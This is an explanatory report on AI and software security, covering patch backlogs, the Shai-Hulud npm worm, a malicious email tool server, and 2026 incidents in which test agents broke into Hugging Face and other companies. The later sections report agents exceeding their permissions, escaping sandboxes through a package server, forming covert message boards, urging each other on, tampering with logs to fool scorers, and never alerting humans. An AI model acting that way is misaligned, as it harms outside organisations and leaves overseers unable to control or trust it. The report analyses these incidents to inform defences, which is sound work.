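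Patches can also hurt people who have not installed them. Suppose a hospital installs every patch 60 days after its release, and the makers of its software announce five flaws a year that criminals then exploit. On average, the hospital has 5 × 60/365, or about 0.8, of these flaws unpatched at any time. If AI discovery raises the number announced to 25 a year, the average rises to about four. The hospital becomes easier to break into even though every program it uses is improving. It would benefit only if attackers would otherwise have found the same flaws themselves, or once few old flaws remain.

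So far, VulnCheck has found only two of Anthropic's 442 CVE entries exploited in real attacks. That might mean Mythos mostly finds harmless flaws, or that patches arrived in time.

AI discovery therefore probably already favours browser makers and cloud companies, because they own their code and can update every copy within days. It helps volunteers less, who receive the reports without the staff to handle them. PHP's security team published 15 CVE entries between July and mid-October, and also had to work through more than 100 reports that were invalid, duplicates or impossible to reproduce. Daubois (2026), in *How the PHP Security Team Handles Your Reports*, explains that a team member must read every report and try to reproduce it before anyone decides on it.

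In July the US government announced Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse for flaws that is reportedly built on the coordination system Carnegie Mellon designed. Aspen Digital welcomes it but finds no public explanation of how it will set priorities or help organisations that cannot afford repairs.

### Planted code in package registries

The routine for reporting flaws relies on a program's maker wanting to fix them, which isn't the case when somebody made the code harmful on purpose.

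Programmers rarely write all their own code. They download packages, bundles of reusable code, from public registries such as npm for JavaScript and PyPI for Python, where almost anyone can publish. One package usually requires others, so a single command may install hundreds, often in their newest versions. A package may also run its own script during installation. Whoever controls a popular package can therefore run code on many computers.

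In September 2025 a worm called Shai-Hulud used this to spread through npm.

1. Attackers obtained the login details of people who maintained packages.
2. They published new versions of those packages with extra code inside.
3. Other developers' computers installed the new versions automatically.
4. The extra code searched each computer for passwords and access keys and sent them out.
5. Where it found a key for publishing on npm, it added itself to that developer's packages and published them too.

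The Morris worm had spread in much the same way, between machines that trusted each other. GitHub, the Microsoft subsidiary that runs npm, removed more than 500 infected packages. It then abolished the old publishing keys that never expired, shortened the life of the others, and encouraged developers to use "trusted publishing". A developer names one automated build service in advance, and the registry gives that service a temporary credential for each release, so there is no permanent key on a laptop for a worm to steal. Some installation tools can also ignore versions that are only a few days old, which gives researchers time to examine them first.

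GitHub could impose these changes because JavaScript developers have no other place of similar size to publish. The changes protect honest publishers against theft, but they don't help if the publisher is the attacker.

### The fake Postmark tool server

Agents add to this problem because people install tool servers from the same registries. In September 2025 somebody published an npm package called postmark-mcp, a tool server that let an agent send email through an account with Postmark, an email delivery company. Postmark had nothing to do with the package. It worked as described for 15 versions, but from version 1.0.16 it also sent a hidden copy of every message to the developer's server.

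Postmark says the attacker built up trust over those 15 versions. This seems to have taken only about two days, since ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* (2025) dates the first upload to 15 September and the harmful version to the 17th. The company Koi Security exposed it about nine days later. By then people had downloaded the package 1,643 times, according to Paubox, which sells secure email. The Stack reports that the package disappeared after Koi contacted its developer, but this didn't remove copies already on people's computers.

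In this attack, the agent wrote the email its owner had asked for and addressed it to the right person, but the tool server then added the extra recipient, so no prompt injection was needed. Even CaMeL, the design that checks each action before an agent takes it, would not have detected the attack, because the harmful step happened inside the tool. The mail company could have stopped it by letting the account send only to approved addresses.

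Snyk's *Malicious Package Affecting postmark-mcp package* (2025) shows that the package never received a CVE number. It appears in a separate list of malicious packages, as OSV's *MAL-2025-47604* (2025). The separate list makes sense because users can only remove a malicious package, not patch it. But a company that checks its software only against CVE entries will not find the package.

Similar packages keep appearing. OSV's *MAL-2026-5481* (2026) describes one from June 2026 with almost the same name as an official tool server for databases. It reported details of any computer that installed it, though it may have been a test.

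Registries for agents do only limited checks. MCP's official registry lists tool servers but leaves their code on npm and similar sites. It confirms that a publisher controls the name used in the listing, so a stranger could not list a server under Postmark's domain. The stranger could still list the same server under their own name, because the registry does not yet scan the code. The registry for add-ons to the OpenClaw agent has scanned uploads since February 2026, after researchers found hundreds of malicious ones. Many of these add-ons consist largely of written instructions to the model, so a scanner has to detect harmful instructions as well as harmful code. If a server runs on its owner's computers, the owner can also change it after it passes a check, without anyone downloading a new version.

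Registries could borrow npm's remedies for stolen keys at once, and a waiting period for new versions might have spared many of Postmark's customers.

### Whether a model's flaw can be numbered and patched

A flaw can also lie in what the model does, such as obeying a hidden instruction in an email. The existing system can handle some of these flaws. In 2025 Microsoft gave a CVE number to a flaw in its assistant Copilot that let an attacker's email make it leak company data without a click from the user. Microsoft fixed it on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install. But this was a flaw in a whole product, so Microsoft could block the route by which the data left without having to stop the model from following instructions in emails.

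Flaws that are only in the model are hard to number. PHP's team could group the reports from Calif, OpenAI and the security company Wiz because the reports shared one cause in the code, but nobody can point to the line in a model that makes a trick work. Many of the thousands of injections that the attack tool PISmith found were probably rewordings of a few tricks, but researchers have no agreed way to decide how many flaws they count as.

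Repairs are also difficult to confirm. A programmer can read corrected code and see why an attack no longer works, but someone testing a model can only repeat the attack and count how often it succeeds. A retrained model that still obeyed the attack once in a thousand times would resist it in all of 3,000 trials about 5% of the time (0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). A tester who wants to be 95% sure that the rate is below one in a thousand therefore needs about 3,000 failed attacks in a row. Even then, the result applies only to one wording of the attack on one version of the model, and an attacker will try other wordings.

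The lack of a shared severity scale for such flaws contributed to a dispute in June 2026. After somebody reported a jailbreak of Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5, the US Commerce Department restricted exports of both models, then lifted the restrictions on 30 June. Anthropic then published tests of the same jailbreak on less capable commercial models, which Aspen Digital interprets as an indirect challenge to the ban. For a software flaw, a severity rating and a list of affected products would normally have come before any restrictions.

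*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard form for reporting AI flaws, legal protection for people who test models in good faith, and a coordinator that passes reports to every company whose models may share the flaw. Several AI companies already pay for reports of attacks, but mostly on their own models. A coordinator would be useful even when a flaw has no permanent fix, because companies could at least block a known attack before criminals spread it.

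AI companies have one large advantage over PHP's developers, because they can replace a hosted model for all its users at once. But they can't yet show that the replacement no longer has the flaw.

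## Agents that break into systems themselves

In the earlier cases, a person carried out the attack, and software was the target or the tool. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the model-hosting company Hugging Face, although nobody had asked them to and no outsider had hijacked them with a prompt injection. Anthropic, Meta and Google have since reported break-ins by their own models.

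### From a test to a break-in

OpenAI was measuring how well its models could attack software. It used ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks. In each task, an agent must exploit a particular flaw in a program to obtain a piece of secret text, which proves the attack worked. OpenAI had switched off the safeguards that normally block such attacks. The agents ran in separate sandboxes without direct internet access, but they could all download software packages from the same internal server.

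Some of the tasks were impossible because the flaw in question could not produce the flag. METR, which evaluates AI systems, and a researcher from the AI safety group Redwood Research reconstructed what followed in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). On 8 July an agent stuck on an impossible task discovered that it could create folders on the package server and that other agents could see the folder names. It put a request for help in a folder name. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted more than 1,000 messages this way.

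About 1,200 agents eventually used this message board, and about 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents, so most never used the board. But of 533 agents that were active on it around the start of the attack, over 90% joined in.

The attack was unnecessary even for cheating. Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how to calculate the flag for any task, and could have passed by submitting it. But they had read the paper that describes ExploitGym and concluded that the scorer would also check whether an agent had used the intended flaw. OpenAI's version had no such check, but the agents spent days trying to get past one by altering the programs they were supposed to attack, tampering with the records of their own actions, and gathering information about the scorer.

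On 10 July an agent found working Hugging Face credentials that users had exposed on the internet. The next day, agents found flaws that let them read files on Hugging Face's servers and then run commands there. According to OpenAI, they ran code on 41 servers, copied four private code repositories, and went from controlling one server to having administrator access to several groups of machines in under 13 hours. Hugging Face shut them out on 13 July. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published three days later, reported that the company had found no tampering with its public models and datasets.

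### What the agents were after

OpenAI (2026) said in its first statement that the models had been "hyperfocused" on finding a solution to the test and had taken solutions from Hugging Face's database. METR concluded instead that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the scorer worked. It examined 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour and found that this was the main motive for about 60%, while roughly 30% were mainly looking for solutions or records of other agents' attempts. If METR is right, hiding the answers better would not have removed the main reason for the attack.

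METR's figures are rough. They come from the agents' chain of thought, the text a model writes while working out what to do. METR had six days at OpenAI to study about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long. It therefore relied on AI agents to sort them, and did not have time to check the results carefully. The sorting agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, as did about 5% of the agents involved in the break-in. The other agents in the break-in ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent.

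There is more direct evidence that many agents recognised they were exceeding their task. One wrote that the attack was outside the intended scope, but added, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A few held back. One refused to take part, and another vetoed a plan to email a researcher for access to private data because it considered this social engineering. METR found three to six agents that considered alerting a human, but none that did.

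By late August OpenAI was calling the incident a "warning shot". *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) lists four patterns behind it: cheating to score higher, persistence at tasks that seemed impossible, unauthorised communication, and agents adopting goals from one another. In one exchange, an agent hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's system, and another replied with "GO" and a six-minute deadline.

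### Claude and the simulated internet

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic reported three break-ins in July and a fourth in September. All four happened in "capture the flag" exercises, in which a Claude model had to break into a fictional company's computer and retrieve a flag. The prompts told Claude that it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. None of the prompts listed the systems Claude was allowed to attack.

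| Model | What it did | How it interpreted the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious package on PyPI that 15 outside systems installed, then entered a security company's database with leaked credentials | Kept describing the internet as a simulation |
| Internal research model | Broke into accounts of unrelated organisations | Decided it was on a replica of the internet, then realised its mistake and stopped |
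| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a real company with a name like the fictional one's, downloaded user data and deleted records | Recognised that the company was real but assumed it was part of the exercise |
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task | Anthropic has not yet studied this in depth |

In July, Anthropic thought these cases were closer to operational failures than to misbehaviour, because Claude so often called the internet a simulation in its reasoning. In September, Anthropic withdrew that judgment and said it should not have inferred what Claude believed from what Claude wrote. The same caution applies to METR's findings about motive.

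Anthropic changed its mind largely because of experiments with Mythos 5. Researchers gave individual pieces of evidence from the incident, such as a website's response, to fresh copies of the model. The copies classified 79% of these pieces as signs of a real system, while Mythos 5 had clearly labeled only 1% that way during the incident. Some of this gap is reasonable because the fresh copies were not given the earlier context, including the statement that there was no internet access.

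The model's behavior in another experiment is harder to excuse. The researchers restarted runs from the point where Mythos 5 was about to commit to its plan and added stronger evidence that the internet was real. The share of runs in which the model wrote that its target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it still acted outside its sandbox in about 45% of runs, as often as before. It abandoned its original way of uploading the package only when it received an explicit message that the machine was on the public internet.

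Reminders also wore off quickly. Mythos 5 stopped 90% of the time when a message restating the limits of the task came immediately before its next step, but only 40% of the time when the message came three steps earlier.

Anthropic therefore judged the behaviour misaligned, meaning it departed from how the company wants Claude to act. It blamed recklessness about harm and reasoning biased towards whatever justified carrying on. But it found no attempt to hide evidence, no coordination between agents, and no goal beyond the assigned exercise. The finding on concealment is slightly less reassuring because Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm in 27% of its answers when researchers told it the answer was private, compared with 13% otherwise.

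Meta and Google have confirmed similar incidents, reported in CNN's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026) and The Indian Express's *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (2026). According to The Decoder, METR had already documented dozens of cases of agents misbehaving across the major AI companies.

### The worm that outran its author

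The Morris worm is the obvious precedent, since it also did harm that its author had not intended and could not stop. The trouble also spread in a similar way. The worm moved between computers set up to trust each other, and the agents met on a server that OpenAI had let all of them use. In both cases, outsiders who had not agreed to any of it had to clean up.

But a worm carries out the same instructions everywhere. Morris's program had four ways into a computer and was harmless once administrators had closed them, whereas OpenAI's agents looked for new ways in. On 5 and 6 July, after earlier agents had taken over the package server, OpenAI blocked the route they had used, removed the shared credentials from new work and rebuilt the server, which also erased an older message board. Testing resumed on 7 July, and a day later agents had a new message board and another route to the internet.

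The agents also did not copy themselves. They spread information, such as a working credential or a method that other agents could repeat. OpenAI had started every agent, so it could stop them all at once, which Morris could not do with his worm. It did not stop them in time because, as Fortune (2026) reports, it did not know that they were attacking Hugging Face.

### The employee who misuses access

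In some ways, the agents were more like an employee who abuses a company password. OpenAI had given them credentials for downloading packages, which they used to exchange messages. Many also noted that what they were doing wasn't allowed, then found a reason to continue.

Companies restrain employees partly through fear of dismissal or prosecution. It is unclear what would replace that fear for an agent, and it is hard to hold anyone else legally responsible. In Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*, security expert Marcus Hutchins points out that hacking is a crime only if done knowingly, and OpenAI may not have meant to attack Hugging Face.

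Companies also rely on employees to report each other. If 700 employees joined a plot and each independently had a 1% chance of reporting it, the chance that nobody would is 0.99⁷⁰⁰, or less than 0.1%. About 95% of the agents in the attack were copies of one model, so their judgments were far from independent, and none of them reported it. For the same reason, requiring a second agent's approval protects less than requiring a second employee's, especially if both agents run on the same model. Some agents noted that they had no obvious way to reach a human, so a reporting channel might help a little, though METR found that they did not look for one.

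Unlike an employer, an agent's maker can also retrain every copy of it. Anthropic simulated the Mythos 5 incident and found that Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, while the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so in about 30%. The newer models always stated first, correctly, that the environment was simulated, so they might behave better or worse on the real internet.

### Which defences still hold

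OpenAI concluded that limited permissions, isolation and strong authentication matter as much as ever, but that no single control is reliable. The break-in supports both conclusions. The agents could build their first message board because many of them shared one set of credentials for the package server. Separate credentials with narrower rights would have made this harder. But permissions depend on the software that enforces them, and in June, agents had used a previously unknown flaw in the package server to turn their ordinary access into administrator access.

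The same is true of isolation. A sandbox that makes an exception for package downloads is adequate for a program that only downloads packages, but an agent that cannot finish its task may examine the exception for a way out. OpenAI has since removed the package server from this environment. That is safer than fixing one flaw at a time, which is safe only if the next flaw takes a while to find. In July, finding the next one took about a day.

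Logging worked better at Hugging Face than at OpenAI. Hugging Face's monitoring, which uses a language model to pick out important signals, exposed the intrusion, while OpenAI had several warnings but did not see what they meant. When Hugging Face tried to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events with commercial AI models, the models' safeguards blocked the attack data, so it ran the downloadable model GLM-5.2 on its own machines.

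| Date | Warning | OpenAI's response |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team sees an agent using a message board and forbidden internet access | The leaders who handle the July outage do not grasp its significance |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool detects agents scanning the internal network | On-call staff trace it to ExploitGym and advise that the test need not stop |
| 4–5 July | The package server fails, and investigators find an unauthorised user on it | OpenAI rebuilds the server and resumes testing on 7 July |
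| 16–17 July | Hugging Face announces the break-in | OpenAI asks, as a customer, whether its own data is affected |
| 19–20 July | An alert flags unusual use of the package server's credentials | OpenAI stops the tests and discovers the connection to Hugging Face |

Logs are also less trustworthy when the software they record may tamper with them. METR found that at least 96 transcripts, about 7%, contained false results because agents had disguised which commands they ran. The cases it found were small, obvious tests, and the agents reasoned about deceiving the automated scorer, not people. OpenAI says none of the tampering it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. That is consistent with METR's finding only if OpenAI means something narrower, perhaps that its logs correctly recorded the false results.

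A monitor that reads an agent's reasoning can also be misled by it. One of Anthropic's new monitors would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning led the monitor to conclude that the internet was simulated. Systems that block dangerous actions as they happen did better, and Anthropic found that such safeguards on one of its public models would have stopped the three incidents it studied in depth.

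Outside investigation still helps. METR, for example, corrected OpenAI's account of the motive. But METR could investigate only what OpenAI allowed. OpenAI set the dates, excluded the effectiveness of its safeguards, and could remove confidential details from the report. METR took no payment, but it accepted about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models for the analysis. It also admitted that, while negotiating the text, it considered that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting investigators again. Anthropic's agreement with METR is broader. It runs for at least eight weeks, covers transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and lets employees share confidential information.

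AI companies can impose all of these defences on their own tests, but their incentive to do so is weaker. OpenAI acknowledged that its new controls slow down research, and a break-in mainly harms others. California's suit against OpenAI could strengthen that incentive.

### Bad configuration or a growing problem

Some security experts see the incidents mainly as failures of ordinary engineering. McKerchar, who works for the security company Sophos, calls the Hugging Face break-in "more of a containment story than an attacker story" in *When AI doesn’t know the target is real*. He argues that the basic practices of the past three decades still determine the outcome.

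There is good evidence for this view. Anthropic believes that none of its four incidents would have happened if the exercises had been cut off from the internet as intended. At OpenAI, faulty tasks were a major cause. Its models had never solved 198 of the 898 ExploitGym tasks (22%), but these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. The conditions were also unusual, since the agents had been told to hack something and ran without the normal safeguards. When OpenAI repeated the test with the instructions and surrounding software of its public coding product, the tendency to attack forbidden systems fell by as much as a hundredfold or more.

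A hundredfold reduction is large but may not be enough for a widely used product. If 1% of runs went wrong without the safeguards and 0.01% with them, a million runs would still produce 100 failures. Most customers don't ask an agent to hack anything, so the rate in ordinary use is probably much lower.

Configuration errors also cannot explain every case. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate test in which the UK's AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access, and the model still took unauthorised actions. TechSpot quotes Anthropic as admitting a "failure of operational security" and acknowledging that its models are not "perfectly aligned".

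OpenAI's data on training are the best evidence that the problem could grow. In a training run that contributed to the main model behind the attack, agents probed forbidden parts of their environment more often as training went on. OpenAI found that training had sometimes rewarded this. In one exercise, an agent had to set the time of a social media post, but the website offered no way to do so. The agent took control of the computer it was running on, changed the time, and received full marks. Agents that OpenAI allowed to reason for longer were also more likely to join the message board. Companies want models that persist at difficult tasks, so they are unlikely to train away that persistence.

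Still, more capable models are not always more reckless. Anthropic's internal research model, which was about as capable as Mythos 5, stopped when it realised that its targets were real, although it carried on in most reruns. The newer Claude models did less harm than Mythos 5 in a simulation of the Mythos 5 incident. Anthropic could not find a single cause for Mythos 5's biased reasoning, so it cannot be sure that the improvement will last.

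The clearer danger is that more capable agents can do more damage with the same mistake. On 8 May, an OpenAI agent in training tried to reach the internet through the package server and failed. By 26 May other agents had succeeded, and by mid-July agents had used previously unknown flaws to take over parts of another company's systems. On 19 July, agents running on a different model found a signing key and code that earlier agents had left on the package server, and used them to regain administrator access. Stopping the original agents would not have prevented this, because the key and code they left behind still worked.
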